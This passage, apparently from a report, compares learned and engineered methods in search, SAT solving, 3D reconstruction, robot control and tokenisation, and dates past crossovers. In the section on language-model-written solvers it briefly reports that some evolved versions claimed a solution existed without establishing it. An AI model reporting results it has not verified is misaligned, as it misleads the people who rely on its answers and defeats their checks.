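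Microsoft researchers released E5 in December 2022 and described it as the first model to beat BM25 on BEIR without labelled training data. That makes 2022 a reasonable date for when learned methods took the lead in general search. Later comparisons are harder to interpret because some newer retrievers were trained on data from BEIR's own tasks.

Word matching still beats embeddings on some tasks. In 2025 Weller and colleagues built a test from very simple statements about what people like, with many different combinations of correct documents. Leading embedding models found fewer than a fifth of the correct documents among their first 100 results, while BM25, a word-matching method, found most of them. For text inside tables, *Beyond IID* found that a large embedding model usually helped more than word counts when entries were short, but did better in only 6% of cases when entries averaged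 more than 50 characters. The researchers kept just 32 numbers from each embedding, which may have discarded a lot of detail. Search engines can run BM25 alongside embeddings and merge the results, so they have little reason to drop it.

### How a weak baseline creates a crossover

In 2019 Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommender systems from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers bought, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Each original paper had reported progress, but many had compared their systems with poorly tuned methods or with earlier neural systems that had been tested in the same way.

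On TabArena, tuning and ensembling raise the rating of RealMLP, the ordinary network, from 1217 with default settings to 1474, and that of LightGBM, which uses trees, from 1178 to 1404. At these ratings, the network wins about 60% of the time if both methods are tuned and ensembled, 85% if only the network is, and 25% if only the trees are. Improving only the older method can hide a real crossover, as happened with neural translation on small collections of text.

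A fair comparison should meet these conditions:

1. **Include a simple rival and the best current one.** A linear forecast, BM25 or a nearest-neighbour recommender takes little time to run.
2. **Give both sides the same tuning and ensembling.** Report the time and hardware as well, because a tiny gain may not justify the cost.
3. **Keep the test data out of every choice.** Choose settings on separate data, preferably by rotating which rows are held back. Erickson and colleagues found that a single held-back portion underrated every method and favoured those with built-in ensembling.
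4. **Divide the data as the user will meet it.** On two datasets in *Beyond IID*, a random split where whole groups belonged together reversed the order of about a quarter and a fifth of the pairs of methods.
5. **Set both methods the same task.** They should have the same information and forecast the same period in the same way.
6. **Use many datasets, chosen in advance.** *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that some advantages of deep networks shrink as the number of datasets grows. Results should also be separated by size.
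7. **Remove the new component and retrain.** If several simpler versions compete against one original, allow for their extra chances to win.
8. **Check what a pre-trained model has already seen.** TabPFN's artificial training data avoided this problem, but a model trained on public data may have met the test.
9. **Have someone without a stake repeat the test.** Researchers who built one of the methods usually know how to get the best out of it and may know much less about its rivals.

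## Where engineered methods hold on in exact computation: solvers, geometry and control

Unlike a sales forecast, a proof that a chip design has no faults isn't useful if it's slightly wrong. Suppose checking a design requires answering 10,000 logical questions, and a program answers each one correctly 99.99% of the time. The chance that every answer is right is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

In solving logical problems, reconstructing scenes from photographs and controlling robots, people already know most of the governing rules or equations, so a learned method has less to discover. A program can often check an answer with less computation than it needs to find one. Robots and cars also have to act within a fraction of a second, and a rare error can do serious harm.

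### How an exact solver works

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula made of yes-or-no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software. Suppose a work rota has three rules: if Ann works, Bob works; if Ann works, Carl works; Bob and Carl can't both work. The solver tries the case where Ann works. The first two rules then force Bob and Carl to work, which breaks the third. The solver traces the conflict back to its cause and adds a new rule, that Ann doesn't work.

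If the rota also has 50 unrelated variables, a program that tried every combination would run into this contradiction 2^50 times, or about a quadrillion, while the solver runs into it once. Researchers call the technique conflict-driven clause learning, but it isn't a learned method, because the solver derives the new rules by logic, not by fitting data. When the solver reports that no solution exists, the derived rules also serve as a proof, and a small separate program can check each step.

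Integer-programming solvers search for the best whole-number plan, and they save work by calculating bounds. Suppose the best delivery plan found so far earns €100. For a large group of other plans, the solver temporarily allows fractions, which makes the problem much easier, and finds that even then none could earn more than €98. It can discard the whole group without checking each plan. Modern solvers combine this branch-and-bound method with steps that first simplify the problem and heuristics that find good plans early, according to *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026).

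These solvers are fast because their shortcuts are always valid. A network that is right 99% of the time can't safely discard a group of plans, but it can suggest where to look first. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) trains a transformer to choose the variables on which to split a hard formula. An exact solver then solves the pieces, so a bad choice wastes time but can't make the answer wrong.

### Old solvers on new computers

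Human-written solvers also kept improving. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. These are the numbers of formulas solved, out of 200, with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
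| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the newer software solved 41 more formulas than the old software when both ran on the old computer, and the old software solved 27 more when moved to the newer computer. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Grasp solved only three more formulas on the newer computer, despite 20 years of hardware progress.

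The test somewhat favours the newer solvers. Its formulas come from contests held in 2009 and 2012, long after the old solvers appeared, and developers have often tuned their solvers on this set. Even so, a learned replacement for SAT solvers would have had to overtake engineered solvers that were themselves improving quickly.

### A neural network against a greedy rule

In the maximum independent set problem, a host wants to invite as many people as possible without inviting any two who have quarrelled. In 2022 a team at Amazon reported that a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between people, matched or beat existing solvers on problems like this one.

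*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compared a graph neural network with a very simple rule for a problem like inviting as many people as possible to a party when no two guests may have quarrelled. The rule repeatedly invites whoever has quarrelled with the fewest people still on the list, then crosses out that person's enemies. If one person has quarrelled with four others who all get on, the rule invites one of the four, crosses out the fifth person and goes on to invite the other three.

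On random networks where everyone has five quarrels, the greedy rule found sets 6% larger than the neural network did. With a million people, the rule running on a laptop took less than one ten-thousandth of the neural network's published running time. The Amazon team had compared running times only with a much slower algorithm, so this is another apparent crossover created by a weak baseline.

The network's developers disputed this in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023). After they changed the type of network and one setting, it matched the greedy rule on graphs with three links per node and came slightly behind on graphs with five. They also argued that greedy rules naturally do well when links are sparse. In a second reply, to a different critic, Schuetz and colleagues (2023) cited their own results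 on graph colouring, where they say networks can win on dense problems.

The improved network's tie is less impressive because stronger classical methods do better. When each person has three quarrels, the network's sets reached 94.7% of a theoretical upper limit. Simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones, reaches 98.4%. The best possible result is probably about 99.0%.

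Schuetz and colleagues also report that their network's running time now grows as n^0.8, where n is the number of people, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy rule. The network would therefore eventually become faster, but that could require a very large n. If the greedy rule is still 100 times as fast at a million people, the two would take the same time at about 500 billion.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi propose harder tests, with more than 16 quarrels per person, where even good classical methods should struggle. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) later compared AI methods with classical algorithms on this problem.

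### Algorithms that language models write

A language model can also change a field by writing the code for its solvers rather than replacing them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of candidate programs, has a language model modify them, scores the results, and starts the next round from the best ones (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026). The finished program is an explicit algorithm that a programmer can edit line by line, even though no person designed those lines.

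Such a program is neither hand-engineered nor learned under the main definitions in this comparison, because people didn't write its decisive knowledge directly and nobody fitted its parameters to solved formulas. That knowledge comes from the model, which learned much of it from human publications and code, and from the tests that select the best version.

Early attempts to improve solvers with language models changed small pieces of existing code. *AutoSAT* reports that heuristics written by language models beat an older solver, MiniSat, on 12 of 19 test sets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only four. In August 2025 a solver with model-written changes won the main track of the annual SAT Competition. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, had used three language models to rework mainly one function in a variant of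 Kissat.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 327 solved formulas for the winner and 321 for the standard Kissat, a small margin. The winner solved ten more of the formulas that have a solution and four fewer of those that don't. It was built from a different variant of Kissat, so isolating the model's contribution would require comparing the winner with that variant before the model changed it.

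Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let models edit whole solvers over 70 rounds, starting with five from the 2024 contest. Their best version solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, compared with 334 for the official winner on the same hardware. The models had received feedback only on the 2024 formulas, which makes the result more convincing, but Yu and colleagues ran the test themselves. They also describe the 2025 winner as human-designed, although a model had helped write it.

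People still supplied the rules and the checks in that experiment. In an early trial of 20 rounds without the written rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some versions stopped early and reported that a solution existed without establishing that it did.

In the largest test so far, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) divided 31,809 formulas into 189 families by origin and had an AI agent write new solvers for each family, rather than one solver for all of them. Writing a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that they have no solution by counting the rows.

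For each family of formulas, Green and colleagues compared the new specialist solver with a strong baseline, whichever of the last four competition winners did best on the training formulas. They ran the comparison on formulas the agent hadn't seen. The specialists won in 121 of the 189 families. Their scores, which combine running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, were 12 times better on a geometric average over all families, or five times better when the time to check the answers was included. In one family, including that time turned a 917-fold advantage into a loss, because the solver's proofs were quick to write but slow to check.

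The advantage is smaller in practice. Green and colleagues put specialists into five real systems, and the specialists beat the existing software in only two. Some existing systems don't require proofs, and others use faster methods than plain SAT solving. The specialists also contained no new algorithms. The agents picked suitable techniques from published work, which human programmers could have done if a single family had been worth their time.

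Green and colleagues report that a general solver assembled from more than 100 of their prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. This appears to mean the ranking for formulas that have a solution, because they list a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner. That program, which combines Kissat with a tool for exploiting symmetry, solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the German research group SAtRes. The descriptions of the 2026 entries weren't yet public when Green and colleagues wrote, so it is unclear whether a model wrote any of the winning program's code. Model-written code has won contests, but there is no secure lead date yet.

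Claims outside SAT need the same care with baselines. AlphaEvolve improved the best known packing of 32 circles in a square, but *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open program run with several other models, including a small one, beat AlphaEvolve's score. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* tests ordinary solvers on similar packing problems and reports improved solutions. Another paper is titled *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026).

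### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

The classical way to build a three-dimensional model from photographs relies on geometry. A program finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a window, and matches them between pictures. It estimates where the cameras and points were, then adjusts these positions together until they agree with the photographs as closely as possible.

For two cameras side by side, the distance to a point is

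distance = focal length × gap between cameras ÷ shift between pictures

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras a metre apart, a point that shifts by 50 pixels between the two images is 20 metres away. A one-pixel error in measuring the shift changes the calculated distance by about 0.4 metres. For a point 200 metres away, the shift is only five pixels, and the same error can add 50 metres. Matching many points across many pictures reduces such errors.

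VGGT, a transformer published in 2025, skips these steps and predicts the cameras and the scene from the pictures. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) gives a rough comparison on DTU, a standard collection of photographed objects. COLMAP, the usual classical program, has an error of 0.53 and takes one to two hours, while VGGT has an error of 0.59 and takes about five seconds.

The best method depends on how much accuracy the user needs. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) finds that COLMAP and a related classical program, GLOMAP, are best at placing cameras to within 5 centimetres and 1 degree. A newer version of VGGT, VGGT-Ω, is best when 10 centimetres and 5 degrees are good enough.

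Large scenes have been harder for the learned model. In *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks* (2025), VGGT processed 191 aerial photographs, misplaced some cameras by up to 42 metres and produced several copies of the same building. COLMAP split the area into three models, but each was consistent. This test used the original VGGT, so VGGT-Ω might do better. The original's computation also grows with the square of the number of images, but *VGG-T³* (2026) describes a version whose computation grows linearly.

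Hybrids are an obvious next step because geometry can correct a network's quick first estimate. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes MegaSaM, an influential system for moving scenes that combines a network's depth predictions with classical optimisation. It also notes that several newer systems use less optimisation. This is one sign that a hybrid is temporary.

### Walking and driving

A legged robot with an optimisation-based controller plans its movements from equations for its mass, joints and contact with the ground. Many times a second, it calculates the best sequence of forces for the next moment, applies the first, and starts again with new measurements. If it does this 100 times a second, each calculation has to finish within 10 milliseconds.

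Reinforcement learning moves most of this work to training. A network is trained in simulation, after which the robot needs only a quick calculation for each movement. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, this way. They report that it ran faster than it had with earlier controllers and could get up after a fall. The physics equations were still necessary, but now in the simulator that supplied the training data.

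A modular driving system has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path, while an end-to-end system uses one network trained to turn sensor readings into a path. Dauner and colleagues studied the planning part in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) and found that copying recorded human paths accurately conflicted with driving well in simulation. A planner that copies well can still make a small error, drift into a situation missing from the recordings, and then make a larger error. Their planner, which relied heavily on simple rules such as following the centre of the lane, won that year's nuPlan contest. The contest supplied the positions of other road users, so it didn't test driving directly from camera images, and its result is only weak evidence about newer learned planners.

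### Which obstacles will last

The need for proof will probably last, but it is a stronger reason to keep the checker than to keep the human-written solver. One of Green and colleagues' specialist solvers dropped a minus sign whenever it fell at the edge of a 64-kilobyte block of input. Ordinary tests could easily miss such a fault, but the proof checker rejected the answer. With a reliable checker, users don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote the solver. Writing the proofs can still be difficult. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a model write a complete solver for a related kind of problem, and found that full proofs of impossibility appeared to be beyond it.

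Speed is a less dependable advantage for engineered methods. VGGT is already hundreds of times faster than COLMAP, and a trained robot controller does most of its computing in advance. Engineered methods stay faster when the rule takes very little computation, as in the independent set problem, because a network can hardly do less arithmetic than a program that processes each link about once.

Rare events are hard to handle partly because training data contains few examples of them. Simulation can add more, but only for the dangers its designers think to include. Testing is harder to solve. A car that causes one fatal crash per 100 million miles on average still has a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is safer than that therefore takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and a new version of the software may need fresh evidence.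 Engineered systems have the same testing problem. Their only advantage is in the parts whose safety someone can prove from the rules, such as keeping enough distance to stop, and a learned planner could use the same rule as a final check.

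## How long engineered methods held out: the cases side by side

No learned method has a secure lead in SAT solving yet. One way to estimate how long that might last is to measure how long engineered methods held out in other fields after the first serious attempt to do the same job by learning. In six fields, researchers made such attempts with neural networks between 1988 and 1997.

### Early networks that won small problems

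Most of these early networks did well, but on problems far smaller than the ones people wanted to solve. In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (1989), Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues trained a network to tell the consonants B, D and G apart. The network applied the same weights at every moment, so it didn't matter if a sound came slightly early or late. It identified 98.5% of 1,946 test sounds correctly, against 93.7% for their best hidden Markov model, so it made about a quarter as many errors. But the sounds came from only three speakers, someone had to mark by hand where each vowel began, and training on about 800 examples took days on a four-processor supercomputer.

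According to Hinton and colleagues, such networks didn't displace Gaussian mixtures because neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could cope with many layers and a lot of data, and a network with one hidden layer wasn't enough of an improvement. Some researchers instead put networks inside existing recognisers. In *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*, Cohen, Franco and colleagues improved the accuracy of a hidden Markov recogniser this way.

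In translation, *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, 1997) reports an even larger win for a neural network. After training on 3,000 examples, the network translated 98.4% of new Spanish sentences about circles, squares and triangles into English exactly right, compared with 48.7% for the best version of a rival learned method. However, the vocabulary was about 30 words, and the network took days or even weeks to train, while the rival took minutes.

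The network couldn't simply be made bigger. It had a separate input for every word at each of 14 positions, and a separate output for every word. With 30,000 words in each language and the same hidden layer, it would have grown from 80,360 connections to about 63 million. If training time had grown in proportion, it would have risen from a week to 15 years, even with no extra examples.

*On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) attributes the failure of neural translation in the 1990s to weak computers and a lack of large collections of parallel text, whereas *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) mentions poor early results and hardware. Data was the smaller problem at the scale of this experiment. On an easier version of the task, the network did about as well with 500 examples as the rival did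 with 5,000.

The protein network was limited more by missing information than by computing power. In *Predicting the Secondary Structure of Globular Proteins Using Neural Network Models*, Qian and Sejnowski (1988) gave a network 13 neighbouring amino acids and asked it whether the middle one belonged to a helix, a sheet or neither (called "coil"). It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50–53% for earlier methods on other recently solved structures. *Protein secondary structure prediction with a neural network* reported 63% for a second network. Both scores are modest, because always answering "coil" would have scored 54.7% on Qian and Sejnowski's test set. Qian and Sejnowski concluded that no method limited to nearby amino acids was likely to do much better. The later breakthroughs in predicting whole structures used clues about positions far apart in the chain.

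The most useful early neural network read postcodes. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports an error rate of 1% when the network could reject about 9% of the digits. This was practical for a post office, where a person could read the rejected digits. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* dates the system's widespread adoption to the early 1990s. Learned methods therefore replaced engineered ones in one small part of vision about two decades before they did so for photographs.

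The two game programs fell further short. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski described a network with fewer than 500 weights that played on a 9 × 9 board. After 3,000 games of training, it could beat a commercial program set to a low level. Their earlier network, without convolution, had needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak free program. The better network was still weak in the middle and end of the game. The researchers had only begun to train it on records of human games, the kind of data that the successful networks of 2014 used.

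A year later, Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* presented NeuroChess, which learned to evaluate positions from the results of games. When both programs searched two half-moves ahead, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU-Chess, or about 13%. It won 11 games when GNU-Chess searched four half-moves ahead and NeuroChess searched two. NeuroChess often moved its queen to the centre in the first few moves. A central queen does go with winning in grandmaster games, but only because grandmasters put it there when it is safe.

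Even the 13% overstates NeuroChess's strength, since its network took about 100 times as long to run as a good hand-written evaluation. With 30 legal moves per turn and perfect pruning, it would search nearly three half-moves less deeply in a timed game. NNUE removed this speed obstacle 23 years later.

Backgammon isn't among the cases below because learned methods succeeded there early. TD-Gammon, which learned by playing itself, was competitive with the best human players by the early 1990s.

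### The dates in one table

"Gap" means there is no reliable date or answer. The first attempts listed are the earliest whose results are described here, but some fields had earlier ones. For example, Castaño and colleagues mention a translation network from 1991, and Thrun mentions a 1993 program that learned from whole games of chess. For end-to-end speech recognition, the first attempt is the introduction of CTC.

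| Field | First learned attempt | Lead | Majority use | Replacement | Hybrid phase | Likely trigger | What remains engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 (contest entries) | By 2019 (papers) | 2013, after the lead | Hardware, photographs and training methods together | Same processing across the picture |
| Speech: scoring sounds | 1989 | 2011 | Gap | Gap | Yes, from the 1990s | Hardware and training methods | Frequency bands |
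| Speech: end to end | 2006 | 2020 | Gap | By 2026 (open models) | Yes, until 2020 | Training methods and network designs | Order of the output, in some designs |
| Translation | 1997 | 2016 | 2017 (contest entries) | Gap | Yes, before 2014 | Network design with attention | Gap |
| Chess evaluation | 1995 | 2020 | Gap | 2023 | 2020–2023 | A small, fast network | Search, choice of inputs |
| Go | 1994 | 2015 | Gap | 2017 | 2015–2017 | Move-predicting networks and more hardware | Rules, search |
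| Protein structure | 1988 | 2018 | Gap | Gap | Yes, in 2018 | Deep networks for predicting contacts | Alignments, table of pairs |
| Weather, average accuracy | Gap | 2022 | None yet | None yet | Continuing | Archive of past weather, possibly | Estimate of the starting state |
| Document search | Gap | 2022 | Gap | None yet | Continuing | Gap | Word matching |
| Forecasting time series | Gap | By 2025 | Gap | Gap | 2018 | Gap | Gap |
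| RNA structure | Gap | None by 2024 | None yet | None yet | Gap | Not applicable | Traditional methods still compete |
| SAT solving | Gap | None secure | None yet | None yet | Yes, in research | Not applicable | Solver rules, proof checker |

This section gives no replacement date for translation because announcements of new systems, such as *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), don't show when companies retired their old ones.

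Seven fields have both a first attempt and a lead date, and far fewer have the later dates:

| Interval | Cases | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt to lead | 7 | 14–30 years | 22 years |
| Lead to majority use | 2 | 1 year in both | 1 year |
| Lead to replacement | 2 | 2–3 years | 2.5 years |

The last two rows rest on so few cases that they are little more than anecdotes. Both cases of majority use are based on counts of contest entries, and contestants switch methods quickly. Both replacements are in games, chess and Go, where nobody has to replace expensive equipment or satisfy a regulator. Images and end-to-end speech recognition add only upper limits, of seven and six years respectively.

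The 22-year median has a firmer basis, but the seven waits aren't independent. The first attempts are spread over 18 years, from 1988 to 2006, while all the leads fall within nine years, from 2011 to 2020. These fields drew on many of the same advances in hardware and training methods, so the length of each wait depends heavily on when someone first tried. If Castaño and colleagues had run their experiment in 1987, translation's wait would be ten years longer, even though translation would have been no harder.

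The waits also often start with one task and end with a different one. The wait for images is measured from work on postcodes to work on photographs, and the wait for proteins from work on local shape to work on whole structures. Counting only attempts at the full task would make several of the waits much shorter.

### What the table says about speed, jumps and hybrids

These cases don't show that crossovers are getting faster, though people often claim they are. The waits do tend to shorten when sorted by first attempt: 30 years for the attempt of 1988, 22 and 23 for those of 1989, then 21, 25, 19 and 14, the last for the attempt of 2006. But a wait that began in 2006 could have lasted at most 20 years by now, while one that began in 1988 could have lasted 38. Slow cases that started late are still unfinished, so they are missing from the completed waits. Sorting the cases by lead date removes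 the trend. The three earliest leads took 22 years on average, and the three latest took 23.

Testing another claim, that an abrupt lead brings quick adoption, would take the same kind of adoption count from several fields, which the table doesn't have. AlexNet cut the best error rate by 36%, and a year later most contest entries used neural networks. Deep networks cut errors on recorded phone calls by about a third in 2011, yet in November 2012 Hinton and colleagues still described most speech recognisers as using Gaussian mixtures. The difference probably has more to do with what people counted, contest entries in one case and working systems in the other, than with the size of the jump.

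The claim that hybrids come first fits the cases better. In both speech cases and in translation, hybrids appeared before learned methods took the lead. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) recounts that earlier translation networks had mostly supplied one feature to a statistical system or reordered its candidate translations. In Go and protein structure, the first learned systems to lead were hybrids, and Stockfish became one within weeks of adopting its network. Image classification was the only case that went straight to a learned method, and hybrids entered the contest the following year.

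However, hybrids lasted a long time in speech, so the presence of a hybrid is very little help in predicting when a replacement will follow. Weather forecasting and document search use hybrids today, and either field could keep them indefinitely.

### Fields that never make the list

Comparisons like this one include image recognition, Go and protein structure because learned methods won there. Hardly anyone now has a reason to write the history of a network trained in 1990 for a job that hand-written rules still do better. The 22-year median therefore covers only fields where learning has already won. A forecaster looking at SAT solving needs to know how long the wait is across all fields where people have tried learning, including those where it may never win.

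Unfinished cases help to answer this, because a field that has waited 30 years without a crossover shows that the wait there is longer than 30 years. If every field has the same constant chance of a crossover each year, the expected wait is

expected wait = total years waited in all fields ÷ number of crossovers

The seven completed waits total 154 years, an average of 22. Suppose that in some other fields, researchers first tried learning 30 years ago and the engineered method still leads. The 30 is invented, because the table doesn't give dates for the first attempts in the unfinished fields.

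| Unfinished fields added | Total years waited | Expected wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | 22 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 244 | 35 years | 24 years |
| 7 | 364 | 52 years | At least 30 years |

Including the three unfinished cases raises the expected wait by more than half but hardly changes the median, because the other seven fields have already crossed over. Averaging all ten waits as if those three ended today gives 24 years, which is too low because their crossovers haven't happened yet.

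The formula can also badly overestimate the wait. At the end of 2012, learned methods led only two of the seven fields, after waits of 22 and 23 years. The waits in the other five had so far lasted 6, 15, 17, 18 and 24 years. Dividing the total of 125 years by the two crossovers gives an expected wait of 62.5 years, but learned methods led all five remaining fields within eight years.

The forecast would have failed partly because the chance of a crossover wasn't constant, but rose in many fields at once when deep networks became practical to train. The failure looks worse than it was, though, because the list of seven includes only fields that crossed over. A forecaster in 2012 would have had other candidates to consider, some of which probably still haven't crossed over.

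A fairer sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. The digit reader, the Go network and NeuroChess all appeared in the proceedings of the conference now called NeurIPS. A researcher could take every practical task in one of those early volumes, trace each to the present, and record how long learned methods took to replace engineered ones, noting the tasks where they still haven't.

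## Forecasting which hand-designed parts of current AI systems will be learned next

A forecaster can avoid picking only past successes by naming the candidates before anyone knows the outcome. In today's AI systems, the candidates include several choices people still make by hand: how to split text into tokens, which rule updates the network's weights, how to arrange its layers, what data to train it on, and what software to put around it.

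### Six questions to ask about a part

The finished replacements suggest six questions:

1. **Is there a cheap, agreed score?** Speech researchers could count wrong words, and Stockfish's developers could play tens of thousands of test games. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits* points out that the fields in Sutton's essay have goals that are easy to measure, while most organisations struggle to define theirs.
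2. **Does the learned method improve faster with compute or data?** If so, it should eventually overtake the incumbent, although a small error in either slope can move the date by years.
3. **Are the inputs within reach?** These include the data, the hardware and a training method that works.
4. **Can users afford to run it?**
5. **Can users manage without a proof?** A cheap way to check each answer will also do.
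6. **Does a hybrid already lead?**

In 2020, learned methods took the lead in both end-to-end speech recognition and chess evaluation. Someone who asked these questions in 2015 would have got roughly these answers:

| Question | End-to-end speech recognition | Chess evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, agreed score | Yes, word error rate | Yes, results of test games |
| Faster improvement | Unknown | Unknown |
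| Inputs within reach | Yes | Yes |
| Affordable to run | Probably | No, networks were far too slow |
| No need for proof | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid in the lead | Yes, since 2011 | No |

The checklist would have made speech a strong candidate and chess a weak one, yet both changed in the same year. The answer about the computation needed at run time was correct for the networks of 2015, but NNUE's designer then found a way to avoid most of it. A "no" should therefore lower the forecast probability of a change without ruling it out.

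This test is also easy because the checklist's questions came partly from these two cases. Both ended in a crossover, so we can't use them to estimate how often the checklist would wrongly predict one.

### Past forecasts from trends

Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 forecast for Go extended a trend in ratings and was off by only about a year. He was partly lucky, because progress in the programs he was tracking then slowed, and a new method made up the difference.

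Forecasts based on what researchers write about have done worse. In 2008 Hall and colleagues studied computational linguistics conference papers up to 2006 and listed five rising topics: classification, probabilistic models, statistical parsing, statistical machine translation and lexical semantics. *Studying the Evolution of Scientific Topics and their Relationships* (Uban, Caragea and Dinu, 2021) tracked the closest matches to four of them through 14,737 papers up to 2018. Statistical translation and probabilistic models declined after 2010, classification levelled off, and lexical semantics kept rising, but more slowly.

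Neural networks, which came to dominate the field, were missing from the 2008 list. Counting papers at a machine-learning conference wouldn't have predicted their rise either. Uban and colleagues found that neural networks were a common topic at NeurIPS in 1994, then declined until about 2010, two years before AlexNet. Popularity follows results, so a forecaster should track the challenger's performance even while few people work on it.

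### Tokenisers

A language model normally reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, rather than as letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair. In "low log lot", the pair "l" and "o" occurs three times, so BPE joins them into "lo", then looks for the next most common pair. After many thousands of joins, it has a fixed vocabulary of tokens.

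BPE is the engineered side of this comparison because people wrote its rule for joining tokens. The rule uses counts from data but ignores whether a token helps the model predict text. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) also notes that a model can't revise its tokeniser during training.

The strongest learned rival with a matched test is H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained directly on bytes. A small network turns each byte into a list of numbers. H-Net then compares neighbouring lists and calculates

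boundary probability = ½ × (1 − similarity)

Similarity runs from −1 to 1. At a similarity of 0.6, the probability of a boundary is 0.2, so the two bytes stay in the same chunk. At −0.2, the probability is 0.6, so H-Net starts a new chunk. A much larger network processes only the chunks. Training adjusts the boundaries along with everything else, and H-Net can repeat the process to group chunks into larger ones.

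These are the results for models with 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, trained on the same text with about the same compute. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better:

| Model | Bits per byte | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with BPE | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| H-Net, cutting at spaces and similar characters | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one level of learned chunks | 0.728 | 56.2% |
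| H-Net, two levels of learned chunks | 0.715 | 58.2% |

The two-level H-Net overtook the BPE model after 30 billion bytes of training text, and its lead then grew, which suggests that it improves faster with more training text. But an H-Net that split text with a simple hand-written rule slightly outperformed the one with a single level of learned chunks, so much of the gain came from the rest of the design. Learned chunks helped more where spaces are a poor guide to where text should be split. On a Chinese test, Hwang and colleagues report a score of 66.3 for H-Net with learned chunks, against 59.9 for the BPE model.

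How byte models compare with BPE-style models at predicting text depends on whether researchers match them by size or by training compute. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on bytes. These predicted text better than BPE-style models of the same size, but worse than BPE-style models trained with the same compute, because a byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text. At a billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.6% on a test of manipulating letters and words, compared with 76.4% for the BPE-style model.

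Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained 1,308 models to find the best average token length. For English it was about 3.7 bytes with 10^20 operations of training compute and 3.3 bytes with 2 × 10^21, so the best length shrinks slowly as compute grows. These figures come from models that group bytes internally, as H-Net does.

Their formula can also estimate the amount of compute at which a model that reads single characters would match one that uses BPE. Fitted to ordinary models, it gives a tie at about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, only eight times the compute of the largest run. Fitted to models that group bytes internally, it gives a tie between the same two token lengths at about 3 × 10^26 operations, about 20,000 times the first estimate. These estimates are too far apart to support a predicted date for the crossing.

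The score is also a problem. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte doesn't treat all tokenisers equally, although researchers use it because they think it does. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With 256 single-byte tokens, each byte takes 8 bits to encode. With 65,536 tokens that average 4.5 bytes, each token takes 16 bits, or about 3.6 bits per byte. The second model therefore looks more than twice as good, although both are untrained.

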